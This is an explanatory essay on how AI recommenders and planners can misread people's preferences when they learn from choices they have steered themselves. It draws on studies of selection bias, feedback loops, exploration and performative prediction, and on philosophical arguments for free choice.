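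The probabilities needn't be equal, either. One of their simulations estimated how well a recommender would do if it always picked from the ten best of 10,000 items. A thousand recommendations drawn from the ten items that looked most promising gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 drawn from all of them. The drawback is that this requires a rough idea, in advance, of what the data will be used to estimate. If both the policy to be evaluated and the items people like are unknown, giving every item an equal chance is the best protection against a large error.

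### Comparing like with like

An analyst can also control for people's traits by comparing people who have the same tastes. Among sushi lovers, Aki gets every order whether or not Chiyo is on the menu, and among pizza lovers it gets none. The decoy effect disappears without any weighting, and the analyst learns both what each kind of person wants and what people want on average.

Controlling for traits works only if the recorded traits capture everything relevant to people's preferences, which is usually harder than capturing everything that affected their menus. On the Expedia data, these controls barely changed the apparent effect of the menu on preferences. The improvement in fit from allowing for such an effect fell only from 2,345 points to 2,294. The menu may really have changed what people wanted, but Tomlinson and colleagues think it very likely that traits such as the number of children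 in the party reveal too little about someone's taste in hotels. Analysts can combine weighting with controls. The estimate is then sound if either method's assumptions hold, but it is also noisier.

Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version of this on the video app by subtracting each user's average viewing before comparing categories. This reduced the error in the estimated gaps between categories by 21% but didn't reliably improve the ranking of the categories.

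An AI that checks its own predictions may still miss the bias. Tomlinson and colleagues simulated choices among 20 items and made the menus depend increasingly on people's tastes. Three of their four models became better at predicting choices from the targeted menus and worse at predicting choices from random ones. The fourth avoided this because it had the right traits and the right formula. An AI tested only on menus it had targeted could therefore appear to improve while its estimate of people's preferences got worse.

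### Settling for a range

Wang's own fix assumes only that people choose the option they rank highest, so it applies however the platform assigns menus. It gives a range instead of a single figure.

Suppose the analyst wants to know what share of all users would choose Aki if everyone saw all three restaurants. At least 45% would, because 45% saw all three and chose Aki. At most 50% would, because 50% chose Bella when they could have had Aki. The remaining 5% chose Aki without seeing Chiyo, and might have preferred Chiyo.

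If everyone saw only Aki and Bella, exactly 50% would choose Aki, since every user has already shown which of the two they prefer. Adding Chiyo therefore can't raise Aki's share, and the analyst can rule out the decoy effect without knowing anything about the platform's algorithm. The same calculation shows that at least 90% of the people who like Aki best saw the longer menu, although only half of all users did, which proves that the platform was targeting users.

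The range can be wider. Half the users never saw Chiyo, and any of them might have chosen it, so Chiyo's share could be anything from 0 to 50%.

### Using several markets

Wang shows that an analyst can get exact answers by comparing markets where people's tastes differ but the platform uses the same rule. Suppose that in one city, 5% of all users see the shorter menu and choose Aki, and 45% see it and choose Bella. In another city, the figures are 6% and 36%. Let x be the number by which the analyst has to multiply the Aki figure to correct for people who saw the other menu, and let y be the number for Bella. In each city the corrected shares must add up to 100%:

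0.05x + 0.45y = 1

0.06x + 0.36y = 1

The solution is x = 10 and y = 1.11. People who prefer Aki therefore saw the shorter menu 10% of the time, and people who prefer Bella saw it 90% of the time. The true share of people who prefer Aki to Bella is 50% in the first city and 60% in the second.

The method needs at least as many markets as there are options on the menu, so the longer menu would require a third city. It also assumes that the platform's decision to show someone a menu depends only on what it expects them to choose from it. The platform must use the same rule for this decision in every city, so it can't be running different experiments in different cities. An AI that keeps revising its rule as it learns from the choices it has influenced would cause further problems, which Wang leaves to future work.

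### Choices that nobody could make

Suppose the platform never shows Chiyo to pizza lovers. The weight for a pizza lover who sees Chiyo would be 1 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and there would be no such person to give it to, however many orders the analyst collected. The platform has broken the condition of overlap, which is that every kind of person has some chance of facing every menu the analyst wants to learn about.

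Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, calculated the weighting method's error when overlap fails. The method treats every untried option as worth zero, so its error equals what the untried options would really have contributed. Suppose outcomes range from −1 (worst) to 0 (best), and a plan would really average −0.7. If 60% of the plan consists of options the AI has never tried, all of which would score −1, the method counts them as 0 and rates the plan at −0.1. The AI couldn't distinguish this plan from one that really averages −0.1, however much data it had.

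Overlap often fails in practice. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) write in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that large commercial systems often involve no randomness, so the same person in the same situation always gets the same list. With three items there are six possible orders, and such a system has data on only one of them. Tanaka and colleagues partly get around this by using the randomness in what people click. Someone may click the third item even though it was listed last, which gives some idea of how it would do at the top. This doesn't help with items left off the list, because people can't click on them.

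The same problem affects the training of chatbots. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, used data in which one group of people judged replies by how helpful they were and another by how harmless they were. The first group saw ordinary requests, and the second saw attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. Models trained without mixing the two groups' prompts correctly predicted how either group would judge replies to the other's prompts less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts.

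Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways for an AI to handle options it has never offered to a given kind of person. It can rule them out, estimate their value from other people's choices, or limit itself to plans that rarely use them. They found the third particularly effective for learning good policies. But if the AI has wrongly withheld an option, ruling it out makes the mistake permanent, and limiting its use makes the mistake slow to correct. Estimating from other people's choices works only if those people are similar in the ways that affect their preferences. An AI that never offers home dialysis to patients over eighty can learn what seventy-year-olds think of it, but whatever led it to treat the two groups differently may also make their preferences differ.

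*DOLCE* (2025), a paper on judging new policies from old records, describes two more cautious responses. The analyst can report a range, as Wang does, or switch to a question they can answer from the data. If no pizza lover ever sees Chiyo, Wang's range for Chiyo's share widens to 0–55%.

Keeping overlap requires much less than giving everyone a full menu. If the platform showed Chiyo to one pizza lover in a hundred, it would need about 40,000 pizza lovers to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, what share of them would order there. A large platform could do that and leave 99% of their menus unchanged. But an AI that plans meals for Ana alone would see her choose only about three or four times a year if it offered her fish at one lunch in a hundred.

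## What happens when the AI keeps learning from behaviour it has already steered?

A recommender usually learns in a repeating cycle. It predicts what each person wants, recommends something, records the response and retrains on the record. This is a feedback loop, because the recommendations shape the behaviour the system learns from next. An error in one round can therefore distort the evidence in every later round.

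Suppose Ana likes soup and salad equally. Her canteen's app puts whichever dish she has ordered more often at the top of the screen, and she takes the top dish 70% of the time. She picks her first dish at random. If she picks soup, the app moves soup to the top, and her later orders tend to keep it there. Salad may overtake soup early on, but eventually one dish takes a permanent lead, and she orders it 70% of the time from then on. Anyone reading her order history would conclude that she prefers that dish, although chance decided which one it was.

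*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives an example with two people. One likes drama and horror films, and the other likes drama and science fiction. If a recommender system happens to recommend a drama to both, both rate it highly, so it recommends more dramas and gets more high ratings. It infers that they have the same taste and never recommends the horror and science fiction films that would reveal the difference.

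The usual way to retrain is to pool all the ratings as if they were independent. But what the system shows people in week five depends on its estimates from their ratings in week four. Krauth and colleagues point out that pooling avoids bias only if the recommendations are completely random. The bias therefore comes from steering that follows the system's current estimates, not from steering alone. If the canteen's app chose the top dish by coin toss each day, it would steer Ana just as strongly, but she would order each dish half the time and the record would be right.

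### Do people become more alike?

Early research on these loops tested whether they make people behave more alike. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items arrived and every user picked one item they hadn't picked before. Their choices depended on how much they expected to like an item and on its place in the list. An item in second place had 57% of the pull it would have had at the top.

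One recommender ranked items by overall popularity, one by how well their features matched the user's past choices, one by the choices of the user's friends, and one by patterns in who had chosen what. For comparison, a fifth ranked items at random and a sixth, the ideal, ranked them by their true value to each user. In one set of runs, each system trained once, after 50 steps, and then made recommendations for 50 more. In the other, it trained after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90.

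People with similar tastes should choose similar things, so some overlap in their choices is desirable. Chaney and colleagues measured the overlap between two users as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen, and compared it with the overlap under the ideal recommender. When the systems trained once, the overlap between similar users rose slightly above the ideal level and then moved back toward it. With constant retraining, the overlap exceeded the ideal level in all four systems, and the excess kept growing with no corresponding gain in how much users liked what they chose.

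The users who got the least value, compared with the ideal, tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose the most, because a model that sums up everyone in a few numbers describes them badly. The simulation shows that sameness and low value are correlated, but not that one causes the other. The simulation also leaves recommenders little room to help, because its users already know, on average, 98% of an item's value to them.

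Krauth and colleagues reran a version of this simulated world and, to isolate the effect of feedback, added a comparison system that made recommendations in the normal way but learned from ratings of randomly chosen items. The comparison system recommended more similar items to different users than the system that learned from ratings of its own recommendations, so feedback had made users' recommendations less alike in this world. In a second simulated world, built from real film ratings, feedback made them more alike.

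Chaney and colleagues compared what people chose, while Krauth and colleagues compared what the system recommended, so both findings could be right. Recommenders may make people more alike than is ideal for reasons other than the feedback loop. Krauth and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in assumptions and the amount of data sometimes matter more.

For an AI that learns people's preferences, accuracy matters more than sameness, and the loop reduced accuracy in both worlds. The system that learned from its own recommendations predicted ratings less accurately than one that corrected for feedback, and the twin was usually the most accurate.

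The correction adapts inverse probability weighting to a system that keeps retraining. The system can calculate the probability of each recommendation from its own estimates at the time, without knowing anything else about the person. But many systems never recommend the same film to someone twice, so the probability of recommending a film falls to zero once the person has seen it. The method then reuses the person's earlier rating, on the assumption that they would respond the same way now. On a benchmark from earlier research, the correction reduced the average squared error from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best previous correction reduced it to 1.90.

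The method assumes that people's responses stay the same, so it can correct for steering but not for changes in the people choosing. Krauth and colleagues describe an extension for tastes that vary over time, but it requires a model of how those tastes vary.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) may explain why studies disagree about whether recommenders narrow or broaden what people consume. It used real purchases on Amazon and real listening on Last.fm as the starting point for a simulation, and varied how often users followed recommendations. At the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied consumption. But when the researchers held that rate fixed and tracked users over time, individual variety fell under every recommender. A study that compared heavy and light users of recommendations at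 a single moment could therefore conclude that recommendations broaden people's consumption while everyone's was narrowing. The recommenders may not have caused all of the narrowing, because 40% of the options that the simulated users considered on their own came from their past favourites.

### How a best guess can stop the learning

An AI that learns from behaviour it has steered can also stop learning, even if it calculates correctly. Economists noticed this when studying a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* recounts Michael Rothschild's 1974 finding that such a seller is often in the position of a gambler facing two slot machines with unknown odds, who learns nothing about one machine by playing the other.

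Suppose a seller with no costs can charge any price p from £0.50 to £1.50. The chance that a customer buys is either 1.3 − 0.8p (steep demand) or 0.7 − 0.2p (flat demand), and the seller considers the two equally likely. The average chance of a sale is then 1 − 0.5p, so the expected revenue per customer is p × (1 − 0.5p), which is highest at p = £1.

| Price | Chance of a sale if demand is steep | Revenue if steep | Chance of a sale if demand is flat | Revenue if flat | Average revenue |
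|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 90% | 45p | 60% | 30p | 37.5p |
| £0.81 | 65% | 52.8p | 54% | 43.7p | 48.2p |
| £1.00 | 50% | 50p | 50% | 50p | 50p |
| £1.50 | 10% | 15p | 40% | 60p | 37.5p |

At £1 the chance of a sale is 50% under both curves, so neither a sale nor a refusal is evidence for either curve. After the first customer the seller still considers the curves equally likely, so £1 is still the best price. After a million customers the seller will have learned very precisely that half of people buy at £1, but nothing about which curve is true.

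If demand is steep, the best price is £0.81, and a seller charging £1 gives up 2.8p per customer, or 5% of what it could earn. If demand is flat, the best price is £1.50, and the seller gives up 10p per customer, or 17%. Over 10,000 customers, that comes to about £280 if demand is steep and about £1,000 if it is flat.

The seller can get stuck at £1 even if it starts at another price. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) shows that when a seller faces two possible demand curves and always charges whatever price looks best for the next customer, its prices may settle at the price that reveals nothing about which curve is true. As the seller becomes less sure of the curve, its price moves towards £1 and each sale becomes less informative. For example, if it thinks there is a 60% chance that demand is steep, it charges about £0.95, where the chance of a sale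 differs by only 3 percentage points between the curves.

Planning ahead doesn't always solve the problem. Harrison and colleagues describe Rothschild's finding that even a seller who follows the best possible long-run policy may never learn the truth. The seller values future revenue less than present revenue, so it may rationally decide that an experiment isn't worth what it costs. An AI may therefore stop learning about someone because it is short-sighted, or because it has correctly judged that learning more isn't worthwhile by its own objective.

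In *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, Keskin and Zeevi (2014) give the real example of banks, which often keep the interest rate on a consumer loan fixed for long periods. A bank then knows very well how customers respond to that rate, but may know little about how they would respond to any other.

### Why a steady system reveals little about itself

Control engineers, who design devices such as thermostats and autopilots, face the same difficulty. A good thermostat turns the heating up when it gets colder outside, and the room stays at 20°C. Someone who compared the heating with the room's temperature would find no relationship, even though the heating keeps the room warm. A better thermostat makes the heating's effect harder to learn from its record.

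The mathematics is the same for a thermostat, a price or a dose of medicine. Suppose a patient's blood pressure equals a + b × dose, plus random noise with variance σ². A doctor who wants to know how strongly the drug works has to estimate b. The variance of the usual estimate is

σ² ÷ the sum of (dose − average dose)² over all readings

If the doctor gives the same dose every time, the sum is zero and no number of readings will reveal b. Keskin and Zeevi use an equivalent formula for prices, in which the seller learns how demand responds to price only to the extent that it varies its prices.

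Engineers therefore disturb a system on purpose, and a smaller disturbance requires more readings for the same precision. Suppose the noise in each blood pressure reading has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the doctor alternates between 1 mg above and 1 mg below the usual dose, 100 readings give an estimate of b with a standard error of 1 point per mg. If the doctor goes only 0.1 mg above and below, the same precision takes 10,000 readings.

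Keskin and Zeevi trace part of this research to medicine. In 1976 T. W. Anderson and John Taylor proposed keeping a patient's response steady by estimating the effect of the dose after each reading, then choosing the next dose as if that estimate were correct. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins later showed that the estimates may never reach the true effect, which can leave the patient on the wrong dose. An AI that managed Ana's meals so well that she was always equally content would have a similar problem, because her contentment wouldn't show which of its decisions mattered.

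### What exploration costs, and who pays

The remedy is to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action to learn from it rather than because it looks best now. The seller could charge £1.50 to 20 customers. It would expect two sales if demand is steep and eight if demand is flat. If it treats five or more sales as a sign of flat demand, it will be right about 95% of the time. The test costs an average of 12.5p per customer, or £2.50 in total, which the better price recovers within about 50 more customers.

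The test also leaves some customers worse off. Ten of the 20 would have bought at £1. If demand is steep, eight of those ten go without; if it is flat, two go without and the other eight pay 50p extra.

But the seller could have learned just as much by charging £0.50. The chances of a sale are then 90% and 60%, which mirror the 10% and 40% at £1.50, so a refusal at the low price is as informative as a sale at the high one. The seller's expected loss is also the same, but the customers in the test get a bargain. An AI that really aimed to serve people would therefore prefer the lower price, while a seller that counts only its own revenue has no reason to.

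Later customers don't always benefit from what the seller learns either. They gain if demand turns out to be steep, because the price falls to £0.81, but they lose if it turns out to be flat, because the price rises to £1.50.

The total loss from exploration depends on how much the seller has to learn. If the seller knows that demand follows one of two curves, Harrison and colleagues proved that simple changes to the short-sighted policy keep the total expected loss below a fixed amount, however many customers arrive. If the seller knows only that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, Keskin and Zeevi proved that the smallest achievable loss grows with the square root of the number of customers. With 100 times as many customers, the total loss is about ten times as large and the loss per customer is about a tenth as large. If the seller also knows demand at its current price,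 the loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of customers, because sales at any other price will show the slope of the line.

These results mean that exploration can become rarer over time. Keskin and Zeevi describe a policy by Josef Broder and Paat Rusmevichientong in which the seller divides the selling period into longer and longer cycles, charges test prices at the start of each cycle, and then charges whatever price looks best for the rest of it.

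The seller's task gets harder when customers know it is learning from them. Someone who expects to return may refuse a price she would be willing to pay, hoping for a lower one next time. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* finds that the seller often does best to post prices that reveal nothing useful. An AI learning from Ana's choices could face the same problem if she realised that turning down a good meal today might get her a better one tomorrow.

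Exploration in recommenders takes up users' time. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) argue in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* that people are unlikely to tolerate a system that keeps showing them irrelevant items at random. On a large platform, the users who see the odd suggestions may not be the ones who benefit. Ana is the only user of her meal planner, so she would eat every experimental lunch and get all the benefit.

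### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms suggests how much a recommender can learn from a small disturbance. In spring 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a week, it made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. in the feeds of a randomly chosen 10% of users. Each user got at most one boosted reminder. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

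About 18% of the first group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. The reminders were supposed to reduce late-night use, but the first group's late-night use was almost 15% higher that week, and its total use was 2% higher. Eight weeks later, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so they rarely had a chance to respond, and it got little evidence that could correct its estimate. The reminders broke this pattern, and after the boost ended, the recommender kept using what it had learned. The mix of videos it recommended also changed in the following weeks, with larger increases for categories popular among people who like celebrity content. Time spent on live streams, which this recommender doesn't control, didn't change.

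The platform chose the users at random, so the experiment establishes that the boost increased use. The reason for the increase is less certain, since Luo and colleagues couldn't see inside the recommender. Games gained more than celebrity entertainment, which is odd if the system had discovered an interest in celebrities. People who stayed up later may also have seen more of whatever the system normally shows at night. The theory predicts the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

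If the explanation is right, the reminders were unplanned exploration. They changed at most about one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations, yet the recommender learned something from them that its routine data hadn't shown. It used this to keep people watching at an hour when the campaign was meant to get them to sleep. Luo and colleagues measured use, not wellbeing, so their study doesn't show whether users were better or worse off.

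### Accurate about people, or accurate because of them

A system that influences what it predicts can become more accurate in two ways. It can learn what people are like, or it can move people towards what it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for predictions that affect their own outcomes in 2020. In ordinary machine learning, a model θ makes predictions about data from a fixed source D. In performative prediction, the source depends on the model, so the model's expected error is

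the average error of θ on data drawn from D(θ)

For example, Ana likes soup and salad equally, so without her canteen app's influence nobody could predict her lunch correctly more than half the time. When the app puts soup at the top of the screen, it predicts soup and is right 70% of the time. Its accuracy would be the same if it had no influence and she chose soup 70% of the time on her own. If it pushed the top dish hard enough for her to take it 90% of the time, its accuracy would rise to 90%, though it would have learned nothing more about her tastes.

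Retraining wouldn't reveal the problem. While soup is at the top, predicting soup best fits the data the app collects, so the app leaves soup there. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. A model that put salad at the top would be equally stable.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one available. Suppose Ana would choose salad two-thirds of the time if the app had no influence, and that being at the top gives either dish the same bonus in the noisy-choice formula as before. Soup at the top would still win about 54% of her orders, so an app that started with soup there could keep predicting soup. It would never try salad at the top, which would win 82% of her orders.

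Performative prediction describes how a model changes a population. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that designers also need to model how a system changes each person. In their example, a viewer's attention span halves with each video and then grows by the quality of that video, and the time spent watching is quality multiplied by attention. If one viewer is shown a long run of videos of quality 1, their attention settles at 2, and they watch another such video for 2 units of time. If a second viewer is shown a long run of quality 0.5, their attention settles at 1, and they watch a video of quality 1 for only 1 unit. A system that recorded only watching times would infer that the second viewer liked that video half as much, although the difference came entirely from what it had shown them before.

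Testing a new system on an old system's records has a related flaw. Jadidinejad and colleagues point out that this measures how well the new system imitates the old one rather than how well it serves people. If the old system favoured popular items, the recorded responses are mostly to popular items, so a new system that also favours them will look better than it is. They proposed comparing systems separately on items the old one showed often and items it showed rarely. On two datasets that included responses to randomly chosen items, this improved agreement with the true ranking of systems by 14% and 40%.

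The same thing can happen when people judge an AI's work while seeing its suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, the excerpts were about health and COVID vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Their labels included 40% of those proposed by the language model GPT-4 when they worked without help, and between 81% and 87% when they could see its proposals, depending on how the screen displayed them.

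The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against labels that people had produced independently and 0.79 against labels they had produced after seeing its suggestions. The suggestions could also change what a reader would conclude about the community. With them, the number of excerpts labelled as describing decisions based on data rose from 4 to 19 out of 200. The helpers didn't work faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

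This doesn't prove the suggestions made the labels worse. People working alone often disagreed about these excerpts, and they can miss things. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling in several languages, reported that a language model sometimes found labels people had overlooked, such as "vegetarian" for the speaker of "This doesn't look vegetarian!" But a higher score can't show whether the suggestions corrected people's mistakes or spread the AI's own. Developers who train chatbots on people's judgements would have the same problem if the judges saw an AI's verdict first, because the next chatbot would partly learn the last one's judgements.

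*WhoSaidIt* showed people the model's answer only after they had given their own. This records what each person thought before the AI influenced them, and lets them correct real oversights afterwards. The protection is weaker if the same person labels thousands of examples, because after seeing many of the model's answers they may begin to anticipate the next one.

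## Are free choices good evidence if people are still finding out what they want?

People often don't know whether they like something until they try it, though an observer who sees Ana choose soup usually assumes that she knows. This affects the case for leaving people free to choose in two opposite ways. If Ana finds out what she wants by choosing, an AI that prevents a choice may also prevent the discovery, and the evidence will never exist. But while she is still finding out, many of her choices are guesses, and an AI that assumes she already knows what she likes will mistake those guesses for preferences.

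### What people learn by choosing

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society needs "different experiments of living", because people find out what a way of life is worth by trying it. He thought custom was some evidence of what is good, but the people who formed it may have had too little experience or misread their experience, and a custom that suited them may not suit someone with a different character. He compared finding a suitable life to finding a coat that fits, which has to be made to measure or chosen from a large stock. A recommender that predicts Ana's tastes from those of similar users has the same weakness as custom, because what suits them may not suit her.

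Mill also thought that people get better at choosing with practice. If so, someone who rarely chooses would have a lower β in the noisy-choice model. An AI that took over most of Ana's decisions would then see fewer choices from her, and each would be less reliable. Mill's claim about practice is plausible, but he did not test it.

In *The Case for Freedom* (1960), an extract from *The Constitution of Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued for freedom on the grounds that nobody can know in advance which ways of doing things will turn out best, or even what they themselves will want in future. New goals start with a few people and later spread to others. He concluded that a freedom used by one person in a million may matter more to society than one that everybody uses.

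An AI that serves a whole population has more reason to keep rare options open than one that serves only Ana, because the value of a discovery depends partly on how many other people can use it. An AI that kept only informative options would drop an option that one person in a million would take, since seeing whether a particular person takes it provides about 0.00002 bits on average.

Hayek accepted that if we knew how people would use their freedom, the case for freedom would largely disappear. A writer at Econlib (2017) objected that a government might know exactly what people wanted and still not give it to them. The evidential argument avoids this objection by assuming that the AI aims to satisfy people's preferences. But people can't be sure that a real AI has that aim, so they could have good reason to want freedom from it even if it had nothing left to learn about their preferences.

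Another economist, James Buchanan, denied in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982) that there is always a preference to discover. He argued that people form their preferences in the course of choosing, and don't know what they will choose until they begin. He concluded that even an all-knowing planner couldn't know what they will choose before then. Buchanan was disputing a claim economists often make, that such a planner could reproduce the results of a market from everyone's preferences.

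This conclusion requires more than Ana not knowing what she will choose, because a friend may be sure that she will order soup while she is still reading the menu. Buchanan therefore also appeals to free will. But if nothing settles a choice in advance, the choice is not evidence of an existing preference. It can be evidence only about later choices, and only if the preference Ana forms on Monday lasts until Thursday. So although Buchanan's view gives a strong reason to let people choose, that reason is mostly not about evidence, since an AI that orders for Ana has not failed to observe a hidden preference.

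### Temptation and false beliefs

Even people who know what they want may keep choosing something else. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A system could predict this person's behaviour very well without learning what they value.

Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for false beliefs and for temptation. It represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

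Only some people foresee that they will give in to temptation. In the model's main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth has similar preferences but knows that she would give in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

One test used three trips by the same person. Two ended at a doughnut shop, and one reached the café by Beth's detour. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as random noise. The model that included temptation gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed.

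This is weak support for the method. The margin of error is 7 points, so 54% is compatible with an even split. Nobody could check the answer, because the traveller was invented. The model also assumes that what people want from a distance is what they really want. Someone who thought going to the café was only a good intention could read the same trips as evidence of a real preference for doughnuts.

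The detour is ambiguous too. If there was a closed noodle shop on the longer route, the traveller might have been heading there without knowing it was closed. When people had no other information about the traveller, they explained the detour by a mistaken belief like this more often than by temptation.

Still, the example shows that an option that looks pointless can be valuable as evidence. Beth's detour distinguishes her from someone who simply loves doughnuts. Without the longer route, she might go straight to the nearest doughnut shop. An AI that removed slow routes to save people time could therefore remove the best evidence that they were trying to resist something.

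### Watching someone who is still learning

Alice and Beth know how much they like each kind of food. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still finding this out. The person has fixed tastes and learns how good each option is by trying it. The observer sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it. The observer only watches, whereas the robot in earlier work on the "assistive bandit" helps the person who is learning.

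What the observer can learn depends on how the person learns. One possibility is that she is a "no-regret" learner. Her regret after T lunches is

T × the value of her best dish − the total value of the dishes she ate

She counts as a no-regret learner if her average regret per lunch shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer can then find her favourite just by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. If values run from 0 to 1 and the observer orders according to these guesses, its total regret will exceed the limit on hers by at most 1.

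But the observer may learn nothing else. If Ana chooses soup every day, she has no regret whether soup is the only dish she likes or she likes every dish equally. No method can therefore guarantee that its estimates of her values will approach the truth, however long the observer watches. This matters if the AI has to choose for her when soup is unavailable.

The observer can learn much more if Ana follows the noisy-choice model. She then chooses according to her current estimates of how good the dishes are, and these estimates approach the truth. The observer takes the logarithm of the share of times she has chosen each dish and divides it by β. Suppose β is 1 and she has eaten 67 soups, 24 salads and 9 pastas. The observer would estimate that soup is worth ln(67/24), or 1.03, more to her than salad, and salad ln(24/9), or 0.98, more than pasta.

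Ana's early mistakes stay in these totals but matter less as she eats more lunches, so they don't have to mislead the observer for ever. For example, if the total error in her own estimates grows with the square root of the number of lunches, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error per lunch shrinks towards zero.

This guarantee applies only once Ana has tried every dish, and it is weak if there is a dish she rarely chooses. If an AI never lets her have fish, the guarantee never applies to a menu that includes fish.

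It also assumes that she keeps making mistakes, because β stays the same while her estimates improve. If she became more reliable with practice, as Mill expected, her choices would reveal less and less about every dish except her favourite. The observer also has to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the noisy-choice model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

### Meals that teach nothing

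Ana may eat a dish often without learning how much she likes it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who has fixed tastes but doesn't know them. A seller chooses which goods go into each bundle. The consumer notices how much she enjoys the bundle as a whole and uses this to estimate the value of each good.

Suppose soup and bread are each worth 1 to Ana. She has tried each once on its own, but the soup happened to seem better than usual and the bread worse, so she values soup at 1.2 and bread at 0.8. The canteen then starts serving one portion of each together. She expects the meal to be worth 2, and on average it is, so nothing prompts her to correct either estimate. After years of the same lunch, she will know precisely what the meal is worth but still overrate the soup.

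A different combination could make this worse. If the canteen serves one portion of soup with one and a half of bread, she expects 2.4 and gets 2.5 on average. She can't tell which item was better than expected, so she raises her estimates for both. Her estimate for bread goes up to about 0.84, which is closer to the truth, but the one for soup goes up to about 1.22, which is further away.

Della Lena and colleagues proved that the consumer eventually learns her tastes only if the bundles keep varying enough to separate the effect of each good from the others. If bundles have a fixed size, she learns fastest by consuming one good at a time, with each appearing equally often. The expected total squared error in her estimates is then

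σ² × n² ÷ t

where n is the number of goods, t is the number of bundles she has consumed, and σ² is the variance of the random ups and downs in her enjoyment. For the same total error, she would need about 11 times as many meals to learn about ten dishes as about three.

The advantage of single goods depends on the model's fixed bundle size, which allows only about 0.7 of a portion of each good when two are combined equally. If Ana could have full portions, she would learn more from three meals that each paired a different two of three dishes than from eating each dish once alone. Her total squared error would be 2.25σ² instead of 3σ². The problem therefore comes from repeating the same combination rather than from combining dishes.

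A seller may want a customer to stay mistaken about what products are worth to her. Suppose she thinks product A is worth £12, but it is really worth £9 to her. She underrates product B, which is really worth £11 to her. Each costs £4 to make, and the seller charges whatever she thinks a product is worth. The seller makes £8 on A as long as she overrates it, but could make only £7 on B if she discovered its true value. If future sales matter enough, the seller does best to offer bundles that preserve her mistake. If B were really worth £14 to her, the seller would do better to help her discover that.

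Even a seller who doesn't know what a customer gets wrong can slow her learning by repeatedly offering the combinations she has had most often. Della Lena and colleagues compare this to bestseller lists and other recommendations that favour popular products. They didn't test their model on consumers, and their data on film casts and box-office earnings only illustrate how the estimates change.

An AI that learns from Ana's choices would also learn her mistakes. If she orders soup because she overrates it, her choice is free in the evidential sense, but it shows what she expects to enjoy rather than what she would enjoy. An AI that plans her meals could unintentionally keep her mistaken just by serving the same popular combinations.

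### Does choosing change what people like?

Psychologists have long argued that choosing can change people's preferences. In an experiment that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two with similar ratings, and then rate the whole set again. They usually rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is that people are uncomfortable about giving up something good, so they persuade themselves that they chose well. If so, Ana's choice of soup partly creates the preference that an observer infers from it.

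Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that the same pattern can appear when preferences never change. Suppose a child gives an apple, a banana and a cherry the same rating, then chooses the apple over the banana. Ratings are imprecise, so she probably doesn't like all three equally. Three of the six possible rankings put the apple above the banana:

- apple, banana, cherry
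- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

The cherry is above the banana in two of these three. If she now chooses between them, she should take the banana only about a third of the time, even though her tastes haven't changed. In 2007, Egan, Santos and Bloom ran an experiment of this kind with four-year-olds and stickers. The children chose the sticker they had rejected earlier 37% of the time. The researchers compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting a sticker had made the children like it less.

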